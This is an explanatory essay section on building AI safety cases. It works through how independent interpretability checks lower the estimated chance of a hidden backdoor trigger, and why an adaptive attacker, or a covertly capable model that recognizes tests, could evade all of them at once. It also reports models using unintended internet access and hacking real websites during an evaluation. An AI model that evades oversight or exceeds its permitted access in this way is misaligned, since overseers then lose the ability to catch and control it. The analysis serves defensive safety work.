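### Partial evidence against deliberate misbehavior

Interpretability is more realistic as one of several independent supports for a safety case, and few people would expect a coarse model to be enough alone. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) organizes AI safety research around this idea of defense in depth, with work on building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them after release.

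Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a network contains a hidden trigger. They run 10,000 ordinary tests and find nothing. Since the trigger would almost certainly not appear in those tests, the result is what they'd expect either way, and the chance stays at about 10%. They then search the network's internal states with a method that finds 70% of such triggers and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

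(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%.

If a second method with the same success rate also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1% when its misses are unrelated to the first method's, but stays at 3.2% when both miss exactly the same triggers. The formulas that Barrett, Fox and colleagues use also imply that new evidence adds most when it differs from existing evidence. An imperfect coarse model can therefore be worth having if it fails on different inputs than the other tests do.

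The counterargument is that deliberate misbehavior isn't random. The 70% success rate comes from triggers that researchers planted for an experiment. An attacker who knows how the search works can choose a trigger from the 30% it misses, and can evade the other method the same way. Both methods would then find nothing whether or not there was a trigger, so the chance of a trigger would remain at 10%. A highly capable model that could recognize tests and hide its intentions might similarly defeat several supports at once. To guard against such attackers and models, developers need a guarantee that covers the worst case.

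Which argument applies depends on whether the source of the failure can adapt to the tests. Several partial checks can justify a lot of confidence that the pump will handle a loose sensor safely, because the sensor can't adapt to them. An attacker can adapt, and whether a misaligned model can depends on how good it is at acting covertly. That is why the first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is false, behavioral tests and interpretability evidence could both be much less reliable.

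Worst-case proofs exist only for narrow rules and mostly for small networks, so developers of large language models must get much of their protection from outside the model. For the pump, a separate circuit could block any dose increase while blood pressure is low, whatever the network does. No such circuit can recognize every way a coding model could sabotage software, but developers can limit which systems the model can reach and monitor what it does. These safeguards need testing too. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic didn't notice until a later review.
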